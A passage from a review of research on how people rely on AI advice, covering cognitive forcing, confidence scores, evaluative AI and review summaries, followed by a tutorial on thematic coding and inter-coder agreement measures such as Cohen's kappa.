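| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

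Plain steps gave the best results on both measures of error-finding. Plans were the most popular format, but people located only 57% of the mistakes in them and often saw mistakes that were not there. Splitting the task into smaller problems helped people locate mistakes almost as well as plain steps did, but produced the most false alarms, which can lead someone to reject a right answer.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions about false alarms. Each person searched each format for mistakes only once, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two false alarms in 26 traces and five in 24. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between plain steps and plans in locating mistakes is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

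The difference between what people liked and what helped them is also smaller than Lim and colleagues suggest. Thirteen people preferred plans and 11 preferred plain steps. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people chose plain steps (16 of 50) than any other format.

For the factual questions, the researchers planted mistakes only in the smaller-problem and template formats, so the results for the other four formats come only from arithmetic and logic questions. The formats also differed in length and wording, either of which might have affected how easily people found the mistakes.

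People often disagreed about which step mattered most, even with the steps laid out. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A reader may therefore see from a trace where a calculation goes wrong without seeing how the whole argument fits together.

### What makes a rationale easier to check

A feature of an explanation can help people catch mistakes only if it differs between right and wrong answers. A language model can write a long, polished paragraph for either, so length and fluency mainly make the answer more convincing. A confident tone can help only if it matches the model's chance of being right.

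Sources and quoted evidence are more useful because they can show that the model's answer is wrong. A population table, for example, gives the same figure for Brazil whichever answer the model gives. There is good evidence that sources help when they are accurate and people read them. Plain, separate steps probably help too, at least with calculations and logic puzzles, because readers can check each one.

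Contradictions are a useful warning sign, but they depend on the model making a careless mistake. Most of the contradictions in these experiments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often, so their wrong answers are more likely to come with coherent rationales. Readers would then have to find the mistake by checking the rationale against outside information.

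## Which designs help people rely on AI only when it is right?

Several designs make people follow wrong advice less often, but some also make them follow correct advice less often, and few have clearly improved decisions overall. For example, a warning that only makes people more sceptical will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would count that warning as a success.

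### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision, so that they think for themselves before accepting a ready answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. People chose from about ten options each time.

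A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing a different one. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- They made a decision, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

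The results below are for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point improvement on those meals should have added nearly five points to overall accuracy. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that people also rejected more correct advice. Calculating from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right was roughly 72% for people who saw its advice immediately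 and 67% with cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not report a test of this difference, so it may be due to chance.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and for how much they would like to use the system, but these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

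Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and compared high and low scorers. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (both the ingredient to remove and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The evidence that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking therefore depends on whether one counts fully correct decisions or only the choice of ingredient to remove.

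Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing as changing how much effort people save by accepting the AI's answer, which fits their own account of over-reliance. If people have to think about the problem anyway, they save less.

Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which radiologists who decided first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Experts who have already committed to a diagnosis may need more protection from under-reliance than from over-reliance.

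### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models often write a plan before they carry out a long task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice its faults. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

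One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The researchers measured over-reliance by checking whether people's written feedback identified the mistakes, and under-reliance by checking whether it wrongly rejected the sound drafts.

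People who looked for assumptions over-relied significantly less than those who considered what might go wrong, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Answering both sets of questions was no better than looking for assumptions alone.

An adjusted analysis by Ghosh and colleagues seems to contradict their main conclusion. It found that looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45). But the analysis may have accidentally predicted mistakes instead of accurate answers. It exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the simple comparison, and it makes the tasks with faulty plans look easier than the others, although people did worse on them. If so, the questions about assumptions helped more than the simple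 comparison suggests. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against those questions.

The questions did not significantly increase the effort people reported. As in the experiment with meals, people's favorite design was not the most effective one. They found it more helpful to consider what might go wrong than to look for assumptions.

### Showing how confident the AI is

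A confidence score could reduce both kinds of error by showing people which advice to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this with 72 people in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). Participants used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, deciding after each one whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. Some also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, for example nine times out of ten.

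When people weren't shown the AI's confidence score, they used its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they were shown the score, they used the AI's answer more often if its confidence was above 80%. This happened even among people who had to decide whether to use the answer before seeing it. The scores therefore helped people calibrate their trust, but people's final answers were no more accurate.

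Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few of their own answers to correct. When it was unsure, people did no better than it did. Suppose an AI is 60% sure of a diagnosis, and the doctor would be right in 55% of such cases. A doctor who rejects the advice because of the low score will be wrong more often than one who accepts it.

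A confidence score may help more when people know something the AI does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants this advantage by showing them a person's marital status and withholding it from some versions of the AI. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI was nearly as accurate without it (83%, compared with 84%). Each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy would have been hard to detect. But the later experiments with language models by Steyvers and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues also found that people's answers were no more accurate when they knew how confident the model was.

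People can read a confidence score quickly, but making it reliable is harder because many AI systems are overconfident. A high score on a wrong answer gives people another reason to accept it.

### Evidence for several options

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI systems should often give no recommendation. Miller compares two friends who are both good at difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise. Most decision support works like Bluster, and Miller calls the kind that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

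In Miller's example, a doctor has to identify a skin growth that could be any of seven conditions. The software narrows the list to three but does not choose among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the software shows that the growth's colour, scarring and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

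Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that its explanation usually gives only one side. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to make such evidence easy to find.

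Miller concedes that people may ignore this evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that it will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation. The design is therefore meant for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to consider. A bank that processes thousands of small loans might do better with recommendations.

To put a number on the evidence, Le and colleagues used a measure called the weight of evidence:

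weight = log [P(evidence if the option is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 40% of patients with other conditions. A fever then has a weight of log(0.8/0.4), or about +0.69, in favour of pneumonia. If a normal white-cell count occurs in 20% of patients with pneumonia and 50% of the others, its weight is log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. A patient with both has a total of −0.23, so the evidence counts slightly against pneumonia. (Adding the weights assumes that the two findings are independent within each group of patients.)

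### Does evaluative AI work?

Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 American houses were low, medium or high. The AI was right about six houses and wrong about the other six. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, without a recommendation.

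| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every option chose the AI's wrong answers much less often than people who saw its answer, and its right answers slightly less often. The gap between how often they chose its right answers and its wrong ones was 22 percentage points, compared with 8 for people who saw the answer, so the design did more than make people sceptical. Just hiding the answer did not have this effect. The group with evidence for every option also gave the most accurate probabilities for the three prices, and took about as long as the others.

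This benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, and both kinds of error were equally bad, the recommendation would work better than evaluative AI once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. That figure makes evaluative AI look better than it is, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong price may still choose another wrong one.

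Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up study who saw the evidence for every option chose medium. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the arguments for and against a claim sometimes misled people in the same way.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether some of the words shared a particular theme. Some people had no AI, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

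Benk and Miller nevertheless see an advantage in evaluative AI. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, especially if the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people without AI. Benk and Miller call this lower standard after recommendations a "hidden bias" because it changes which mistakes people make without changing how many. In a criminal investigation, for instance, it could lead to more false accusations.

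But a lower standard of evidence is not always worse. People without AI seem to have been very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations may have moved them closer to a neutral standard. The experiment also cannot show whether evaluative AI made people's reliance more appropriate, because it does not show how often they followed right and wrong advice.

In the third test, from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 doctors and other clinicians decided under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Sometimes they had no AI, sometimes they saw a simulated AI's summary of the patient's information, and sometimes they also saw its recommendations, a few of which were wrong.

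The clinicians made significantly more correct decisions with the summary and recommendations than without AI. With the summary alone, they did not do significantly better than without AI or significantly worse than with both. Neither kind of help slowed them down. The recommendations may have worked partly like a cognitive forcing design, because they appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed an opinion.

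More clinicians preferred the version with recommendations than any other, though opinions differed sharply. Some used the recommendations to check their own decisions, while others thought the advice lacked nuance and could bias them. By contrast, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster in an informal survey at one of Miller's talks. People may like the idea of a careful adviser more than they like working without an answer in an emergency.

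### Telling people about an AI's weaknesses

Another option is to tell people where an AI is weak, but this is likely to help only if they can recognise the cases where the weakness matters. A doctor who knows that an X-ray system often misses heart failure can be careful with patients who have swollen legs. A general warning that the system makes mistakes gives the doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

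In their experiment on incomes, Zhang and colleagues warned half the participants that the AI did not take marital status into account, although this was the most informative fact about a person's income. These participants used the AI's answers about as often as the others did. That was reasonable, because the missing fact barely affected the AI's accuracy, but the experiment is therefore little evidence of how people respond to warnings about more serious weaknesses.

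In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave people a much less specific warning. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food, with suggestions from a language model. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust, based on a model's answers to survey questions. On average, the AI wrote about 20% less of the text for people who had seen the chart.

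Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so people seem to have become warier of the AI in general rather than rejecting only the suggestions that reflected its values. That may be a good result in personal writing, where people's own words matter. In a diagnosis, the same wariness could lead people to reject correct advice. The experiment had no right or wrong suggestions, so it measured how much people relied on the AI but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

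### What people see first

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported an experiment on AI summaries of customer reviews, which Amazon places above the reviews. They asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog lead, as possible purchases for a friend. People rated each product after reading its description. They then saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews, rated the product again, and then saw the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative.

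The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first.

People underestimated this influence. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but the summary changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%. So someone who says they pay little attention to AI summaries may still be influenced by them.

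Showing the evidence before the AI's summary is a mild form of cognitive forcing, since people have to start forming an opinion without the AI. This order reduces the influence of good summaries as well as bad ones. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it led to better choices, because there was no correct opinion of the camera or the dog lead. The summaries in the experiment were also less balanced than real ones usually are.

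Putting the evidence first also takes away much of the convenience of a summary, which saves people from reading everything it covers. This drawback is greater when people are in a hurry. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw AI advice before making a decision rather than after.

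## How are people's comments on explanations coded into themes?

In thematic analysis, researchers attach a short label, called a code, to each passage in people's comments that bears on their question. They then build themes, which are patterns of meaning that connect many of the coded passages. Researchers often use this method alongside ratings, because ratings can show that people trusted an AI system more when it explained its advice, and comments may suggest why.

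Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, collected ratings and comments from eight professional sleep scorers. These specialists search overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and pulse for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when they diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The scorers worked with an AI system in four phases. In two, the system marked only the predicted start of each arousal. In the other two, it also showed its confidence and which parts of which signals had influenced the prediction.

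At the end, the scorers rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 10. Confidence in their own manual scoring averaged 8.4. Trust in the AI averaged 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. There were only eight scorers, and Kraft and colleagues report no statistical test of the differences.

The extra trust may not have been deserved. The AI had learned from one hospital's scoring. By that hospital's standard, scorers who reviewed their own work with the AI's help improved from 0.42 to 0.56 on a scale that penalises both missed and false arousals, where 1 is perfect. But they did not improve on average when judged against a consensus built mainly from the scorers' own unaided work.

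Kraft and colleagues also report that, relative to the AI's own accuracy, scorers did about 30% better with explanations than without when they reviewed their work. But each condition used a different patient's recording. Scorers averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13%. The rest of the 30% comes from the AI itself doing worse on the recording with explanations (0.66, compared with 0.75).

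The higher trust score has several possible causes. Explanations might have helped scorers check the AI's suggestions, or they might just have made the system look more competent. Comments can help researchers decide which of these to investigate.

### How the question shapes the answer

Comments come from several sources. Free-text answers are easy to collect from hundreds of people, but they are often very short and the researcher can't ask what someone meant. One sleep scorer, asked to justify saying that the explanations had helped, wrote only "Confidence". This could mean the scorer's own confidence or the AI's confidence score on the screen, and an interviewer could have asked which. Think-aloud transcripts, like those of clinicians talking through sepsis cases, record what people say while making a decision, which makes the comments less dependent on memory.

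Researchers have to transcribe spoken material before they can code it, and punctuation can change its meaning. Braun and Clarke (2006), in *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, contrast "I hate it, you know. I do" with "I hate it. You know I do".

The wording of a question also affects what people say. Kraft and colleagues asked, "Did the explanations for the AI-determined arousals help you with their validation?" All eight scorers said yes. The researchers next asked them to justify their answer, so the comments are mostly reasons why explanations helped. Scorers had no obvious place to report that an explanation had misled them. A more neutral question would have been, "What, if anything, did you do with the explanations?"

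A comment's meaning can also change when researchers separate it from the question it answered. Kraft and colleagues list "95% correctly marked" among the comments that connect trust with explanations. But the comment does not mention explanations, and the appendix gives it as an answer to a question about the AI's tendency to mark too many arousals. The researchers took it as a sign of misplaced trust because the scorer who wrote it had added many false arousals at the AI's suggestion, so their conclusion rests as much on the scorer's behaviour as on the comment.

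In another comment, a scorer describes wondering why the AI had marked something when it gave no explanation, and looking up the reason when it gave one, then deciding "who was right". The scorer was asked how their approach differed with and without explanations, and the original answer begins "Not at all, except that". The main text omits those words, which makes the explanations seem to have changed the scorer's approach more than the scorer said.

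### Codes, codebooks and themes

A code records what a passage says or implies, and one passage can have several codes. In one example, a woman explains that she and her partner had thought about changing a name but that it was "too much like hard work". Braun and Clarke gave this passage two codes, "Talked about with partner" and "Too much hassle to change name".

A codebook defines each code and gives rules for when to apply it. The rules for when not to apply a code are often the most useful, because similar codes tend to overlap.

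A theme is broader than a code and has to be relevant to the research question. In a later article, *Everything changes… well some things do*, Braun and Clarke distinguish themes, which have a shared meaning, from topic summaries. Their example is clothes shopping by disabled people with limited mobility. "Barriers" is a topic summary because it groups missing toilets, crowded rails and high shelves without identifying what connects them. The same comments could support a theme, such as the claim that the built environment discriminates against disabled people. In research on AI, "Problems with explanations" would likewise be a topic summary.

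Some researchers use the questions they asked as their themes. Braun and Clarke count such studies among the worst examples of the method, because the researchers have sorted the answers without analysing them.

A theme doesn't have to appear in a set share of the comments. Clarke and a colleague studied how people talked about lesbian and gay parents on 26 television talk shows. They identified six main themes, which appeared in between two and 22 of the shows, and chose them for what they revealed about the research question.

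### The six phases

Braun and Clarke divided thematic analysis into six phases in 2006 and renamed them in 2022.

| Name in 2006 | Name in 2022 | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarising yourself with the data | Familiarising yourself with the dataset | Reads everything, more than once, and notes first ideas |
| Generating initial codes | Coding | Works through all the material and labels relevant passages |
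| Searching for themes | Generating initial themes | Groups codes that seem to belong together |
| Reviewing themes | Developing and reviewing themes | Checks each theme against its coded passages and then against all the material |
| Defining and naming themes | Refining, defining and naming themes | Works out what each theme claims and where it stops |
| Producing the report | Writing up | Chooses quotations and connects the themes to the research question |

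The new names correct a misunderstanding. "Searching for themes" suggested that the themes were already in the comments. Braun and Clarke had objected to this idea from the start, and criticised researchers who wrote that themes had "emerged" from interviews. The word "emerged" hides the analyst's decisions about which passages matter and what connects them.

Analysts go back and forth between the phases. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and universities about explanations of language software. Whenever an answer fit no existing code, they created a new one and recoded the earlier interviews.

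### Where codes come from

Analysts can develop codes from the comments themselves (inductive coding) or start with codes from a theory or earlier research (deductive coding). An analyst coding the sleep scorers' comments deductively might start with the four accounts of over-reliance (effort, verifiability, overload, and perceived competence and responsibility) and look for signs of each. That would make the results easy to compare with other studies, but the analyst might overlook anything the accounts don't cover, such as one scorer's surprise that the AI had marked arousals while the patient seemed to be awake.

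Many studies take some codes from the literature and develop others from the data. Dhaini and colleagues sorted the explanation methods that people used into categories from the literature, but developed other codes from the interviews. Even an analyst who develops every code from the data has expectations about what people will say. Researchers can't get rid of these expectations, so Braun and Clarke ask them to state their assumptions.

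Analysts also choose how far to go beyond what people said. One sleep scorer wrote, "The explanations helped but were not decisive in my decisions". An analyst could take this literally, to mean that explanations played a minor part, or might see a professional insisting that the decision still belongs to a human. Many of the experts whom Kraft and colleagues approached declined to take part in the study, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that their expertise would become public, which gives the second reading some support. But this comment came from someone who did take part, so an analyst would need to find the same concern in other comments before building a theme on it.

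### Three families of method

Thematic analysis covers several methods, which Braun and Clarke now sort into three families. They differ most in how they treat disagreement between analysts.

In coding-reliability methods, several people apply the same codebook independently and then measure how often they agree. If they disagree, the codebook is unclear or somebody has made a mistake. These methods suit a hospital that wants to know how many of 500 comments contain complaints about confusing heatmaps.

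Codebook methods also use a structured list of codes, but mainly to organise the material. Analysts can change the list as they go, and they usually don't rely on measures of agreement between coders to justify their results.

In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Braun and Clarke, analysts build themes through their own interpretation, so two analysts may reasonably build different themes from the same comments. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, used this method to study 12 people who used language models as research assistants. Two of the researchers grouped the material independently and then discussed where their interpretations differed. They did not calculate how often they had agreed, because they wanted to bring out more than one interpretation.

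Braun and Clarke warn that researchers can't simply blend these families, because they define a theme differently. In practice, the boundaries are less clear. Dhaini and colleagues call their analysis reflexive and say that another researcher need not reach the same themes. But they also settled discrepancies by consensus, and they report that 11 of the people they interviewed (73%) had low satisfaction with current explanation methods. They ask readers to treat such percentages with caution, which is sensible given the small sample.

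### Coding four comments

The example below illustrates the method and is not Kraft and colleagues' own analysis. It uses four scorers' answers when asked why explanations had helped. The answers are quoted from the study's appendix, which gives them in translation from German.

| Comment | First code |
|---|---|
| "Explanation was the confirmation for me" | Confirmation |
| "In case of uncertainty it definitely helped and was often conclusive" | Tie-breaker |
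| "The explanations helped but were not decisive in my decisions" | Own judgement decides |
| "For arousals where I wasn't quite sure" | Unclear |

The first two codes are easy to confuse, because in both cases the explanation leaves the scorer surer than before. A codebook could separate them like this:

| | Confirmation | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The explanation supported a view the scorer already held | The explanation settled a case the scorer was unsure about |
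| Apply when | The comment says the explanation confirmed or agreed with something | The comment mentions doubt and says the explanation resolved it |
| Do not apply when | The comment mentions doubt before the explanation | The comment calls the explanation helpful but mentions no doubt |

The fourth comment fits neither code. It mentions doubt, so the exclusion rule keeps it out of "Confirmation", but it doesn't say that the explanation settled anything, which "Tie-breaker" requires. The simpler solution is to widen "Tie-breaker" to cover any explanation that *helped with* a case the scorer was unsure about, which would include this comment. The alternative is a new code for explanations that helped with a doubtful case without deciding it, but a code for a single comment of seven words would not be much use.

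The drawback of the wider definition is that the code no longer separates explanations that decided a case from those that only slightly influenced the scorer. The analyst also has to recheck the other comments against the new definition. Here the recheck changes nothing, because the third comment doesn't mention doubt.

"Confirmation" is also a weak theme because the scorer doesn't say what the explanation confirmed. It may have been the scorer's own view, as the definition assumes, or the AI's suggestion, which the scorer then accepted. This difference is important for a study of over-reliance, but coders can't tell from the comment which was confirmed, whatever coding rule they use.

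### Two themes from the same comments

If the definitions are right, all three codes describe scorers who had begun to form their own view and then used the explanation to support it, to help with a doubt, or as one consideration among others. An analyst could group the codes under the theme "The explanation is a second opinion".

The analyst then tests the theme against the rest of the comments. The scorer who looked at the AI's reasons and then decided "who was right" supports it. Another scorer, who doesn't, found the work faster with explanations because "you can rely very much on the AI having marked everything important", and seems to have treated the AI as the first opinion. (This scorer was only partly right about speed. They were 1.5 times as fast with explanations when the AI's suggestions were there from the start, but took about twice as long with explanations when reviewing earlier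 work.) The analyst should limit the theme to some of the scorers and report the exception.

A second analyst might notice that most of the comments are about feeling sure. One scorer wanted confirmation, two mentioned uncertainty, and another, answering a different question, liked AI support for giving "more confidence and speed". This analyst could create the theme "Explanations relieve doubt" and treat the comment that explanations weren't decisive as the exception.

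The two themes would give a designer different concerns. Scorers who treat an explanation as a second opinion still check the AI against their own judgement, which may protect them from its mistakes. But if explanations relieve doubt, they may do so just as well when the AI is wrong. The comments can't settle which theme is closer to the truth, because none of them indicates whether the AI's suggestion was correct. The two analysts could have reached different themes even if they had used the same codebook and agreed on the code for every comment, since a codebook does not determine what the coded comments mean together.

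### From 3,099 answers to four rationales

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, applied the method to a larger set of comments. The study surveyed more than 450 people from over 30 countries about eight pairs of imaginary products, such as an app that recommends restaurants paired with one that recommends investments. People chose which product they would be more likely to trust and which would give its users better results. They could explain each choice, and they wrote 3,099 answers in total.

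Inie began by coding about 500 of the answers inductively. Each code was a possible answer to the research question, such as "accuracy" or "risk of bias". Inie gave some answers two codes. One person disliked a product's use of personal data but expected that data to make the product more accurate, so Inie coded the answer for both privacy and higher accuracy.

This first round produced about 80 codes, some much broader than others. Some codes had to be defined carefully to keep them distinct. "Personal relevance" was for people who said a product met their own need, such as an investor who wanted help with trading. "Perceived usefulness" was for vaguer answers or ones about other people's needs, such as "This would make the work of lawyers easier".

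Many people chose a product only because they disliked the other one. This code was common but not very informative, because the survey had partly created the reason by making people choose between two products even if they trusted neither.

By this point, new answers were adding few new codes. Inie went back to earlier research on trust, grouped the related codes and drafted five rationales, or lines of reasoning that make a system seem more or less trustworthy. Inie then tested the rationales on the remaining 2,500 or so answers, coding them more deductively and revising the rationales when an answer did not fit. The whole process took about three months. One of the five rationales overlapped so much with the others that Inie merged it into them, leaving four.

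| Rationale | Premise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human favouritism | A system cannot perform as well as a person | "I trust human based recommendations better" |
| Black box | People should not trust what they cannot question and explain | "Contains more information of how it works" |
| OPSEC (short for "operations security") | People should be cautious about any use of AI | "I wouldn't trust anything driverless period" |
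| Wicked world, tame computers | Many real problems are too messy to reduce to calculation | "Computers are better with numbers than texts" |

Only the black-box rationale is directly about explanations. Some people who reasoned this way wanted to know more about how a product worked, while others wanted an expert to check its output. For the second group, an explanation would be useful only to someone who could judge it. One person preferred the legal tool for lawyers to the one for jurors, because a juror "wouldn't even know how to question the response".

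People who shared a rationale could still reach opposite conclusions. Under "Wicked world, tame computers", one person doubted that software could diagnose a skin condition from a photograph, while another thought photographs were a more accurate basis for diagnosis than recorded speech. The four rationales describe what people considered when deciding whether to trust a product, but do not predict which product a person would choose.

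These people all judged short descriptions of products that did not exist, so their answers show what they expected of AI rather than how they would react to an explanation of real advice. Some also misread the descriptions. Several preferred a driverless bus to a driverless lorry because they assumed the bus would have a driver.

### What themes show about frequency and cause

The four rationales do not show how common each kind of reasoning is. Inie mostly avoids giving numbers, partly because people do not write down everything they think. Someone who didn't mention privacy may still have cared about it. Comments were also optional, and each person wrote about seven on average, so 70 answers with the same rationale could have come from 70 people or from ten. The participants came from a website for paid studies, and too many were from Europe and South Africa for the group to represent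 the world.

Claims about frequency are hard to avoid entirely. Inie describes some codes as "prevalent" and attributes some views to "many respondents". Braun and Clarke point out that such phrases help to convince readers that a theme is real, but question how informative they are. Counting words can understate a theme. "Fair" and "ethic" (including "ethical" and similar words) each appear only three times in the 3,099 answers, but people who worry about bias or surveillance may be thinking about ethics without using the word.

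To estimate how common a rationale is, researchers would need to ask everyone in a representative sample the same question, apply a fixed codebook and count people instead of comments. They would also need to show that different coders apply the codebook consistently.

Comments are even weaker evidence about causes, because the reason someone gives for a choice may not be what produced it. In Inie's survey, one person said they trusted a product more because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the description had called the same technology "weighted networks". This suggests that wording can affect trust, but one comment can't show whether it changes people's choices in general.

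Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested that in a companion experiment, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, which showed 954 people the same imaginary products with randomly varied descriptions. Some descriptions made a product sound human, such as a restaurant app that "understands your dining preferences", while others were more mechanical. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the products that sounded human, although the wording seemed to matter for some kinds of product. They also gave similar reasons for their choices whichever descriptions they had seen.

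A similar experiment could follow up on the sleep scorers' comments. If explanations mainly work as tie-breakers, they should change decisions most when scorers are unsure. Kraft and colleagues already let scorers rate their confidence in each arousal, from "very uncertain" to "fully confident". Researchers could collect such ratings before the AI's advice appears, show explanations for a random half of the suggestions, and compare how much the explanations change uncertain and confident decisions. If they also knew which suggestions were right, they could check whether the explanations helped unsure scorers decide correctly.

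## How reliable is thematic coding, and does what people say match what they do?

If one researcher finds 40 comments that call an AI system's explanations confusing, a second researcher with the same codebook should find roughly the same 40. Otherwise the count depends on who did the coding, so researchers often compare the results of independent coders.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read 100 comments and decide whether each one mentions confusion.

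| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A applies the code | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A does not | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. But they would agree on many comments even if they coded at random. Each coder applies the code to 40% of the comments. By chance alone, both would apply it to 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and neither would apply it to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 0.52. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

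kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, agreement above about 0.6 is "substantial", so these coders fall just short.

Kappa can be very low for rare codes even when coders agree on almost every comment. Suppose two coders read 100 comments. Both apply a code to one comment, each applies it to three that the other doesn't, and neither applies it to the remaining 93. They agree on 94% of comments, but they would agree on about 92% by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. Kappa is low because they agreed on only one of the seven comments that either coder marked.

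Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, assumes much less chance agreement when a code is rare, and it gives about 0.94 for the same coding. A researcher who reports only one of these figures can therefore make the same work look poor or excellent.

Cohen's kappa compares two coders. For larger teams, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, even when some of them skipped some comments. It can also count a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. With two coders and a simple yes-or-no code, alpha is close to kappa (0.59 in the first example).

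### Four coders who could not agree

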